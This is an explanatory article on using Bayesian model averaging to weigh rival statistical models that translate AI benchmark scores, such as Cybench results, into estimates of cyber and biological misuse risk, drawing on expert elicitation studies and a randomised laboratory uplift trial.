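# Bayesian model averaging across rival models that link AI evaluation scores to real-world risk

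## From a test score to a risk estimate, and what model averaging does

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) combines the predictions of rival statistical models into one. An analyst assigns each model a probability before seeing the data, revises it according to how well the model predicted the data, and then averages the models' predictions, weighted by the revised probabilities. Statisticians developed BMA for problems such as choosing which variables to include in a regression. It has recently come up in AI safety, where developers and regulators have many test results for AI systems but no agreed way to turn them into estimates of harm.

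Cybench is a cybersecurity benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Its 40 tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve a hidden string. For their October 2025 estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took the 55% scored by Anthropic's AI system Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the state of the art. Suppose a reviewer has that score and must estimate how much more likely a successful ransomware attack on a company becomes if criminals can use the system.

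The score alone cannot settle this, because it is the share of puzzles solved, and an attack depends on much else. Murray and colleagues split expected harm into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. An AI system could change any of these. Cybench tests little that is directly relevant to some steps of an attack, such as social engineering (tricking people into handing over access), so the team had to assume that puzzle-solving gave some indication of ability at those steps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts. In their view, benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists, and they do not measure how likely or how consequential its use would be.

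Tests of safeguards have the same gap. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, and criticised presenting these observed frequencies as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic system, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. The scores are similar, but users send hateful or toxic requests more often, and when the team multiplied each failure rate by that category's share of real queries, the estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. These figures estimate exposure rather than injury, and the team notes that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

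Multiplying by prevalence is a simple *link model*, meaning a statistical model that turns an evaluation score into a probability or amount of real-world harm, or a probability of success at a harmful step. In misuse cases, the quantity of interest is often *uplift*, which is how much access to an AI system changes a person's or group's chance of succeeding at a task. If a criminal group would succeed 20% of the time without the system and 30% with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

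Checking a link model requires *outcome data*, which are observations of what the model predicts. These data can come from a trial in which some participants attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without one, but not from another benchmark run, which produces only another score. Outcome data are scarce. For chemical and biological weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places the main evidence gap in the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates. It describes comprehensive studies of real effects as rare and expensive, with legal and ethical limits on what researchers may do. Another difficulty, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), is that real tasks often have fuzzy objectives and results that are hard to measure.

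### Three things the reviewer does not know

The measured score is uncertain. If the 40 Cybench tasks were a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, a score of 55% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The score also depends on test conditions, since a model will usually solve more tasks if it is allowed several attempts at each. An evaluator can account for this uncertainty by entering a range of scores into the link model instead of a single score, and Murray and colleagues built their risk models to accept such a range. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, raises the more basic concern that evaluators commonly treat a score as a measurement of capability without specifying what "capability" means for that benchmark.

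The numbers inside a link model are also uncertain. If the reviewer settles on a straight line, so that the chance of a successful attack rises steadily with the score, they still have to estimate its slope. For one of their nine attack scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for a best guess at each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. The researchers then fitted probability distributions to the answers and ran random draws from them through the whole chain, so that the final estimate reflected the uncertainty in each input.

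But the relation may not be a straight line, in which case estimating its slope carefully is of limited help. The chance of success might stay flat until the system can solve the hardest puzzles and then jump, or skill at puzzles might matter very little to a real attack. Experts disagree on questions this basic. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that one group took strong Cybench results as a sign of substantial help to criminals, while another thought isolated puzzles were a poor guide to messy real operations.

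BMA addresses this last problem, the uncertainty about which link model is right. The usual alternative is to pick one model and treat it as if it had generated the data. According to Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, this leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions that are riskier than the analyst thinks. Another option is to average with fixed weights. The nine-scenario study did something similar with its experts, using one expert's answers for each simulated case and giving every expert the same chance of selection. BMA updates the weights using the outcome data, giving more weight to link models that predicted those data better.

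### The two equations

Let $M_1, \dots, M_K$ stand for the *candidate set*, the list of $K$ rival link models over which the reviewer averages. Let $y$ stand for the outcome data, and $\Delta$ for the unknown quantity of interest, here the chance that an attack succeeds when criminals use a system with a given score. In the notation of Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, the averaged prediction is

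$$p(\Delta \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)\, p(M_k \mid y)$$

The upright bar reads "given". On the left is the final answer: how probable each possible value of $\Delta$ is, once the data are in. On the right, $p(\Delta \mid M_k, y)$ is the same kind of answer from candidate $k$ alone, after the analyst has fitted it to the data. The reviewer multiplies it by $p(M_k \mid y)$, the candidate's posterior probability, which serves as its *model weight*, and adds up the results over all $K$ candidates. The weights come from Bayes' theorem:

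$$p(M_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_k)\, p(M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid M_j)\, p(M_j)}$$

Here $p(M_k)$ is the *model prior*, the probability the reviewer assigns to candidate $k$ before seeing the outcome data, and $p(y \mid M_k)$ is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed data $y$ under that candidate. The denominator sums the same product over all candidates, indexed by $j$, so that the weights sum to one.

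The marginal likelihood takes a little more explaining, because a candidate with an unknown slope does not give the data a single probability. It gives a different one for each slope. Writing $\theta_k$ for the unknown quantities inside candidate $k$,

$$p(y \mid M_k) = \int p(y \mid \theta_k, M_k)\, p(\theta_k \mid M_k)\, d\theta_k$$

The factor $p(\theta_k \mid M_k)$ is the *parameter prior*, the distribution that the analyst gives to those unknowns before seeing the data. The integral averages the probability of the data over every possible slope, weighting each slope by the parameter prior. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) points out that BMA thus averages at two levels, first over parameter values within each candidate and then over the candidates.

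If an analyst spreads the parameter prior over a huge range, most of that range fits the data badly and lowers the marginal likelihood. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that almost certainly lies between −1 and 1. Bell-shaped priors with scales of 10 and 100 are both nearly flat over that interval, yet switching from the first to the second cuts the candidate's posterior probability roughly tenfold. Two reviewers who agree on the candidates, the data and the model priors could therefore still arrive at very different weights if they choose different parameter priors.

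The formulas have no separate symbol for the evaluation score because each candidate model takes the score as an input and predicts the outcome. Adding a hundred benchmark results without corresponding outcomes would therefore not change the weights.

Statisticians compare two candidates using the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of their marginal likelihoods on the same data. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two candidates start with equal weights, and that one gave the outcome data a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.1. The Bayes factor is 2, and the weights become two-thirds and one-third. If the better-fitting candidate predicts attack success of 30% and its rival 60%, the averaged estimate is 40%, compared with 45% under equal weights. On the scale that Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery proposed in their 1995 article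 "Bayes Factors", a factor of 2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", but here it lowers the estimate by five percentage points.

### Where the method comes from, and when it is optimal

Fragoso and Louzada (2015) credit Roberts with combining predictions in this way in 1965, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites Edward Leamer's 1978 book *Specification Searches* among the early sources. The integrals were often intractable, so the method was not widely used until the simulation methods of the 1990s. David Draper's paper on assessing and propagating model uncertainty and Kass and Raftery's article both appeared in 1995, and the 1999 tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues brought together methods, worked examples and software.

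The tutorial reported that BMA predicted new data better in its examples. In an example on liver disease, a higher death rate among the patients a method classed as high-risk meant better prediction. That rate was 81% under BMA, 75% under a standard stepwise procedure and 72% under the single most probable statistical model, but each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 points. A commenter whose response was printed with the tutorial called this "hardly a rousing victory for BMA", but conceded that repeated splits of the data would probably show a small but real advantage.

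The theoretical case for BMA is stronger if the prior is correct. According to Yao and colleagues, BMA is then optimal. Suppose that in each of many worlds, one model is drawn from the list with the probabilities in the model prior, its parameters are drawn from the parameter prior, and data are generated from the result. Across all those worlds, an analyst who uses BMA will do as well as the data allow. This argument holds only if the process that generates the data is on the list.

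Statisticians call a set of candidate models *closed* (M-closed) when one of them is the true data-generating process, though nobody knows which, and *open* (M-open) when none of them is. In a third case, M-complete, the analyst has a true model in mind but leaves it off the list because it is too hard to compute or explain. Nobody has such a model for AI misuse. With a closed set, the weight shifts towards the true model as data accumulate. Yao and colleagues explain that with an open set, the weight still concentrates on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the real process by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between distributions. That candidate can therefore end up with nearly all the weight even though it is wrong.

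Link models for AI risk almost certainly form an open set, because a curve from benchmark score to attack success is a drastic simplification of a relationship that keeps changing. Jackson and colleagues observe that defenders adapt and attackers change tactics, while most current risk models capture a snapshot. This also makes the model prior harder to interpret. *Forecast combinations* defines it as the probability that a model is the true one, which is strictly zero for a known simplification. A reviewer can still use the numbers as relative credence in the listed candidates, but a weight of 0.9 then means that a model is much the best of these candidates on these data, not that it is 90% likely to be true.

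Jackson and colleagues nonetheless suggest that averaging over several risk models may be the most defensible approach, and they point to BMA's record in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting. The weather comparison makes BMA look better suited to AI risk than it is. Forecasters can check each prediction against the next day's temperature and correct their weights daily, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. BMA is best treated here as a disciplined starting point whose guarantee does not carry over. Alternatives such as stacking do not assume that one of the candidate models is true.

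An evaluator first lists the candidate models, with a prior for each model and a prior for the unknown parameters inside it. The evaluator then looks for outcome data on which the candidates disagree, and calculates the weights and the averaged risk. The next step is to check whether judging all the candidates on the same data treats them fairly, and whether candidates that fit equally well still predict different risks. Since the set of candidates is probably open, the evaluator also compares the weights with those from stacking or another method before using the averaged estimate in a safety decision.

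## Writing down the rival link models

A candidate set can start from a disagreement between experts. In 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, ran a small study on Cybench that recorded one such disagreement in enough detail to turn it into formulas. Murray and colleagues described a cybercrime group that sends targeted phishing emails to a company in the S&P 500 index, gets in, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. They asked experts to estimate the group's chance of success at only one step, developing and deploying the malware, assuming that the phishing had worked and the group had full access to an AI system. The baseline without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated for another study.

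The experts then looked at five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. Cybench lists a first-solve time for each task, which is how long the fastest human team took, and the five times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI system could reliably solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group for five minutes, and wrote down a second estimate.

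Of twenty people invited, nine took part, and two of those left after an hour. Seven answered every question, but the team later dropped two of the seven, who turned out to have misread it. That leaves five complete sets of answers, three from Group A and two from Group B. The appendix also has partial answers from two more people, presumably the two who left early. These are the group means of the second estimates, for the five experts with complete answers:

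| Hardest task the AI system can solve | First-solve time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 41.7% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58.3% | 33.0% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 71.7% | 38.0% |

Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so an AI system that can solve hard technical problems would supply the skill they lack. It also thought that the harder tasks were close to real malware work in their complications. Group B replied, in effect, that malware development involves many connected problems, while a puzzle is an isolated one, and that few people know how to use an AI system well enough to benefit.

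On the hardest task, the three members of Group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and both members of Group B gave 38%. An equal average of the two group means is about 55%, which is not close to any expert's answer. Averaging the five people instead gives 58%, because Group A had one more member left. Murray and colleagues fitted a single curve to the combined answers, with a wide interval whose width they attributed largely to the split between the groups. But a single curve with a wide interval suggests that the truth is probably somewhere in the middle, which neither group believed.

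It makes more sense to write one candidate per argument than one per expert, because the experts influenced each other. On the fourth task, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after the discussion. On the fifth, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the task was to whether it resembled a real network. The groups talked separately, so the five answers are closer to two opinions than to five. Writing one candidate per expert could therefore produce near-duplicates, which can distort the weights.

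### Turning the two arguments into formulas

Let $h$ be the first-solve time, in hours, of the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, and let $P(h)$ be the chance that the criminals succeed with the malware. Let $b$ be the chance without AI, here 0.25. One formula can hold both arguments:

$$P(h) = b + (c - b)\,g(h)$$

The function $g(h)$ starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the AI system becomes able to do more of the technical work. The ceiling $c$ is the chance of success when the system can solve every technical problem the group meets.

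If missing skill is the main obstacle, as Group A argued, the ceiling is close to 1. With $c = 1$, Group A's mean answer on the hardest task implies $g = 0.62$, so the AI system would turn 62% of otherwise failed attempts into successes. If much of the work is the tangle that Group B described, the ceiling is lower. Keeping Group A's value of $g$ for every task and lowering only the ceiling, from 1 to 0.46, brings the formula within about two percentage points of Group B's mean on all five tasks. So the two groups could agree on what Cybench shows about technical ability and disagree only about how much of malware development is technical.

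Group B's other argument, that few people can use an AI system well, leads to a different formula. Let $u$ be the share of criminal groups that can, and put the ceiling back at 1:

$$P(h) = b + u\,(1 - b)\,g(h)$$

With $u = 0.28$, this gives the same numbers as a ceiling of 0.46. Success rates alone could never distinguish the two models, however many attempts someone observed. Their predictions would differ if AI systems became easier to use, because that would raise $u$ but not the ceiling. A trial that trained half its participants to use the system could also distinguish them.

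Formulas like these simplify the opinions behind them. One member of Group A doubted that an AI system would help with evading the software that companies use to detect intruders, which is a reason for a ceiling below 1. Group A's mean also dips between the second and third tasks, and no formula in which $P$ rises steadily with $h$ can reproduce that. The same expert said they found the third task tedious rather than creative, so the dip may be partly because first-solve time is a rough measure of difficulty.

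### Other shapes for the link

Five people in a two-hour workshop will not have thought of every plausible relation, so a reviewer can add some standard shapes. The table below shows them for the same malware step, except for the last row, which covers the whole attack.

| Candidate | Formula | Unknown quantities |
|---|---|---|
| No link | $P(h) = b$ | $b$ |
| Gradual rise | $\operatorname{logit} P(h) = \operatorname{logit} b + \beta h$ | $b$, slope $\beta$ |
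| Threshold | $P(h) = b$ below $\tau$, and $b + d$ from $\tau$ upwards | $b$, jump $d$, threshold $\tau$ |
| Saturation | $P(h) = b + d\,(1 - e^{-h/k})$ | $b$, total gain $d$, speed $k$ |
| Bottleneck elsewhere | $P_{\text{attack}}(h) = \min\{P(h),\, q\}$ | those of $P(h)$, and $q$ |

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. Drawing the straight line on that scale keeps the probability between 0 and 1 however far the line extends.

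Several of these shapes appeared in the nine cyber risk scenarios that Murray and colleagues built. One expert gave the same estimate for every benchmark task on one risk factor, which amounts to "no link". The estimates for an attack on a large electricity utility looked more like a threshold. The reasoning was that the AI systems of late 2025 could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Saturation is unavoidable for any step that already works most of the time, and the team did not ask for new estimates where the chance of success without AI was 85% or higher.

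The link can even slope downwards. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large company, the estimates of expected harm were lower with late-2025 AI than without AI. One stated reason was that AI tools would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. The team also attributed part of the drop to uncertainty ranges that were too narrow and symmetric. The result is therefore weak evidence for a negative link, but it is still a reason not to force every slope to be positive.

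The bottleneck candidate represents the belief that better malware would make no difference because the criminals get stuck at another step. Its formula in the table caps the attack's success rate at $q$, the success rate of the hardest other step. If $q$ is 10%, the attack stays at 10% with or without the AI system. Multiplying the steps' success rates would not capture this belief. If the other steps succeed together one time in ten, raising the malware step from 25% to 72% raises the whole attack from 2.5% to 7.2%, nearly tripling the criminals' chance of success.

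Not every disagreement needs another candidate, but one is worth adding when the mechanism matters outside the range that the experts discussed. A reviewer could match both groups' answers on the hardest task with a single candidate, the gradual rise, by giving $\beta$ a parameter prior wide enough to include a slope of 0.37 per hour for Group A and 0.11 for Group B. However, this would replace the ceiling in Group B's argument with a shallower slope. Cybench has one task with a first-solve time of about 24 hours. For an AI system that could solve it, the gradual rise with Group B's slope gives an 83% chance of success, while the formula with a ceiling gives at most 46%.

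### Making a candidate scorable

A curve alone cannot earn a model weight, because it has no marginal likelihood until it assigns a probability to every result that could have occurred. For a trial in which $n$ independent teams attempt the task with the same AI system and $y$ of them succeed, the usual choice is the binomial distribution:

$$p(y \mid P(h)) = \binom{n}{y}\, P(h)^{y}\, \bigl(1 - P(h)\bigr)^{n-y}$$

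If five teams out of ten succeeded, a candidate with $P(h)$ fixed at 0.72 would have given that result a probability of 0.08, and one with $P(h)$ fixed at 0.38 would have given it 0.18. A real trial would probably need a looser distribution, because the binomial assumes all the teams have the same chance of success, and teams differ in skill.

Every unknown in the table then needs a parameter prior, including the baseline, the ceiling, the slopes and the threshold $\tau$. The 25% baseline was itself a forecast, and if the true figure is 15%, every curve that starts from 25% is wrong in the same direction. A prior that lets $\tau$ lie anywhere up to 24 hours includes thresholds above five and a half hours, which make the same predictions as "no link" for every AI system the pilot considered.

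The experts' answers can help to set these priors, but the pilot collected only single numbers, so the reviewer has to choose how wide to make each prior. The five-point spread within Group A is a poor guide because its members had just spent the workshop talking to one another. A Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability, with parameters 7.2 and 2.8 has a mean of 72% and a standard deviation of about 14 points. It carries roughly as much information as ten observed attempts, which is already a lot of weight to give three opinions. The same answers cannot then serve as outcome data, because they would only measure how well each candidate model agrees with the experts who inspired it.

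All candidates also have to predict the same thing. Participants in the pilot asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had, how good they were at using AI, and whether the system could solve the task every time or only once. Two experts who assume different answers may give different numbers even if they agree about the link. SaferAI's later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), uses a tighter definition, under which an AI system "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten and mostly fails on anything harder. A reviewer should settle such points first and write down only the differences that remain.

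### Nine scenarios with one structure

The later method applies the pilot's question to a whole attack instead of one step. The team picks scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. In the cyber domain, it cut 560 combinations to nine, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. The team then splits each scenario into factors, estimates each factor without AI, and assigns it a benchmark. Experts estimate how the factor changes as an AI system solves harder tasks on that benchmark, and a simulation combines their estimates into expected annual damage.

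For the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting initial access or moving between machines. The attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the scenario, so the chances multiply:

$$P(\text{attack}) = \prod_{i} P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $s_i$ stands for success at tactic $i$, and $B$ is the score on the benchmark assigned to that tactic. Each estimate assumes that the previous tactic worked. Where any one of several techniques would be enough, the formula combines them as alternatives instead of multiplying them.

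Small changes to each probability can have a large effect on their product. If an attack has five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, its overall chance is 17%. Raising each step to 80% gives 33%. A modest benefit at every step could therefore become a large one overall, but an expert who overestimates each step by ten points would also put the attack's chance at 33% when it is really 17%.

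The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Some factors depended on one benchmark and some on the other. Estimates of uplift rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are more relevant or because the ones chosen covered a wider range of difficulty. Rival link models can therefore differ in their input score as well as their shape. BMA can handle that, provided the models all predict the same outcomes.

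Human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. The team approached 43 people to find nine experts, each of whom had to produce 50 sets of estimates (ten factors at five levels of difficulty) and revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

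Murray and colleagues observed that the AI estimators tend to agree with the more conservative human experts. According to the methodology paper, the AI was also much more sceptical about how useful a model with a perfect Cybench score would be to an attacker, because the benchmark contains only puzzles. Group B makes the same argument, so eight of the nine scenarios probably lean towards its side of the dispute over link models, although nobody intended this. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

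The factors are also largely independent. More criminals may try an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed, but the number of attackers in these scenarios does not depend on the success rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two situations are equally likely: 100 attackers with a 10% chance each, or 200 attackers with a 30% chance each. The expected number of successes is 35, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance gives 30. Using one expert's answers throughout each simulated case recovers some of this dependence, because an expert's general pessimism then affects every factor. Modelling the rest would take much more elicitation. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations.

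### Asking about the steps or about the total

The structure may be the most doubtful part of the model. Suppose the experts broadly agree on each narrow question but would give very different figures for total annual damage. Then they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and the organisers have settled that disagreement for them by choosing the structure. Agreement on the narrow questions would make the final estimate look more certain than it is. A structure can also leave out the most important effects, such as many attackers moving into a profitable kind of crime, or companies improving their defences because they are losing money. On this view, it is better to describe the AI system in full, ask experts to estimate the annual damage directly, and have them explain their answers.

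In SaferAI's case for splitting the question, Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer well, because a broad one makes an expert weigh many considerations at once. Unlike a single total, separate estimates also show where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide which step to block. Experts who disagree about a total may just be picturing different attacks.

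The last reply is weaker than it looks. The methodology paper concedes that experts can picture different mechanisms even for a narrow step, and that their combined answers may not describe any coherent attack. The pilot asked about only one step and still drew several questions about what that step involved. The paper also accepts that explicit pathways miss possibilities that an expert's overall judgement might cover, and its formulas omit the usual allowance for unlisted routes to success.

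BMA lets analysts avoid choosing between the models in advance. One candidate can multiply the probabilities of the steps, and another can link the score directly to the success of the whole attack, with a parameter prior taken from experts who answered only that question. A trial that simulated complete attacks could test both. It could not test a direct estimate of annual damage, which depends on how many criminals try and how companies respond, so the objection still applies to the figure regulators would most like to have.

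### How far anyone has used BMA for this

Published applications of BMA to rival models linking evaluation scores to harm are hard to find, and there may be none. The nine-scenario study comes close, but it gives its experts fixed, equal weights, and they all fill in the same model structure. Jackson and colleagues recommend averaging over several risk models, and they say the field has not agreed on which structures to use. They list fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and others, and note that results are hard even to compare when groups model the same scenario in different ways.

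*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical surrogate on the results of past uplift studies to forecast the uplift of a new version of an AI system from its benchmark scores. Evaluators would then run human trials only as spot checks, or when the forecast passes a set limit. Such a surrogate is a link model fitted to outcome data, which the expert-based studies lack. Its builders still have to decide whether uplift rises steadily with the score, jumps at a threshold or levels off. The paper also suggests that the scores that predict biological risk may differ from those that predict cyber risk.

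## Finding outcome data that can tell the candidates apart

Model weights are only as relevant to real-world risk as the data used to calculate them, and benchmark results are the easiest data to collect. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine laboratory experiments. A candidate that predicted an AI system's score on this benchmark very accurately from scores on older biology tests would deserve a high weight as a model of scores, but its accuracy would not show whether access to the system makes a person more likely to succeed in a laboratory.

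Better benchmarks improve the input to every link model. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone making a real decision. One is that developers can run some benchmarks as often as they like. If they use those runs to tune a system to the test, its score rises more than its underlying ability, and every candidate starts from a number that is too high. Correcting the score improves all the candidates' predictions but gives no reason to prefer one candidate over another.

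### Trials, simulations and incident records

In a randomised uplift trial, the organisers randomly choose which participants get the AI system, then count successes in both groups. Any difference too large to be luck is due to access. The trial's result is the closest match to what a link model for uplift predicts. However, the participants are volunteers in a supervised laboratory rather than criminals, and a trial cannot measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do.

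A simulated environment, such as a copy of a company's computer network, lets researchers run a complete attack that would be illegal anywhere else, and repeat it with different AI systems. Murray and colleagues hope that each measurable step in a risk scenario will eventually have an evaluation that closely mirrors real conditions. If the AI system attacks alone, the results are outcome data for a candidate model of autonomous attacks, but only another evaluation score for a candidate model of criminals who use the system as an assistant. Testing the second candidate requires comparing human teams with and without access to the system. The builders also decide how alert the simulated defenders are, and lax defenders would inflate every success rate.

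Incident records describe actual harm, but they rarely include the number of attempts. Suppose attackers without AI succeed once in a hundred tries, and a database lists 20 successful AI-assisted attacks. The database would look the same whether attackers made 2,000 AI-assisted attempts, which would mean no uplift, or 200, which would mean AI multiplied their success rate by ten. Exposure can also differ greatly between types of request. In the figures Yu and colleagues used, chatbot users asked for sexual content over a hundred times as often as they asked about self-harm.

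Selective reporting adds a bias that more records do not remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 AI-assisted attempts succeed, and that investigators record half of the successes and a tenth of the failures. The database then holds 150 successes and 70 failures, so the success rate appears to be 68% instead of 30%. A reviewer can add the reporting rates to each candidate model as unknown parameters. But without separate data on reporting, their priors will largely determine the model weights.

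### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

The best outcome data so far come from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) They randomly assigned 77 people to a group with AI systems and internet access, and 76 to a group with internet access only. The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

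Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody could combine the products into anything dangerous. They set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

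The primary endpoint, which the team chose in advance as the main test, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The other results were somewhat better for the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the full sample. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

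Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is for a single task, so it does not contradict the 0.79 for the whole sequence.

The pooled analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. This does not mean the odds are six to one against the "no link" candidate. The regression treats the ratio as continuous, so it assigns zero probability to a ratio of exactly 1, whereas BMA gives "no link" its own prior probability.

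### Bayes factors from the trial

To compare candidates on the primary endpoint, start with the internet group's 6.6% as a known baseline. "No uplift" then predicts 6.6% in the AI group too, and "three times" predicts 19.8%. The probability of exactly 4 successes among 77 people comes from the binomial formula, and the number of ways to choose the four cancels from the ratio:

$$\text{BF} = \frac{0.066^4 \times 0.934^{73}}{0.198^4 \times 0.802^{73}} \approx 840$$

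So the data favor "no uplift" over "three times" by roughly 840 to 1, but over "1.4 times", which predicts 9.2%, by only about 2 to 1.

However, fixing the baseline ignores the uncertainty in the internet group's own result. Five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%. If the true baseline were 3%, tripling it would give 9%, or about seven successes among 77 people, and seeing only four would not be surprising. The "three times" candidate can therefore fit the data fairly well if the internet group was a little lucky.

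The remedy is to treat the baseline $b$ as an unknown quantity with a parameter prior, and to make each candidate predict both groups. For a candidate that multiplies the baseline by $r$, with every baseline from zero to one-third equally probable in advance, the marginal likelihood is

$$p(y \mid M_r) = 3\int_0^{1/3} \binom{76}{5} b^5 (1-b)^{71} \binom{77}{4} (rb)^4 (1-rb)^{73}\, db$$

The range stops at one-third because tripling anything higher would give a probability above 1. The table includes a ratio of 2.25, which a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted for the trial (27% with AI and 12% without).

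| Candidate | Predicted rate with AI, if the baseline is 6.6% | Probability of 4 in 77 | Odds for "no uplift", baseline fixed | Odds for "no uplift", baseline uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | 6.6% | 0.18 | – | – |
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | 0.083 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 2.25 times | 14.9% | 0.0053 | 33 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 0.00021 | 840 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

Allowing for uncertainty about the baseline cuts the evidence against tripling from 840:1 to 15:1. The lower figure depends on the prior for the baseline. If each doubling of the baseline is equally probable under the prior, which gives more weight to low baselines, the ratio falls to about 7:1.

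The choice of endpoint matters just as much for a weak link. On growing cells alone, where 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without, the same method favours "1.4 times" over "no uplift" by a little more than 2 to 1. On the primary endpoint, it slightly favours "no uplift". A reviewer cannot multiply the two Bayes factors, because growing cells is part of the core sequence and both results come from the same people.

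A strong link therefore looks unlikely for these novices, tasks and AI systems. The primary endpoint alone does not rule one out, but the pooled estimate across all five tasks also has an upper limit below three. Whether there is a weak link remains open. With a baseline success rate of 6.6% and a true ratio of 1.4, a trial would need nearly a thousand people in each group before the typical Bayes factor reached 10 to 1. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rates were much lower, which is the main reason the trial provides so little evidence about small effects.

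### Benchmark results from the same period

Anyone looking only at benchmarks would have expected a much larger effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from the Virology Capabilities Test in the experts' own specialties. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest AI systems at 55% to 61% in May 2026.

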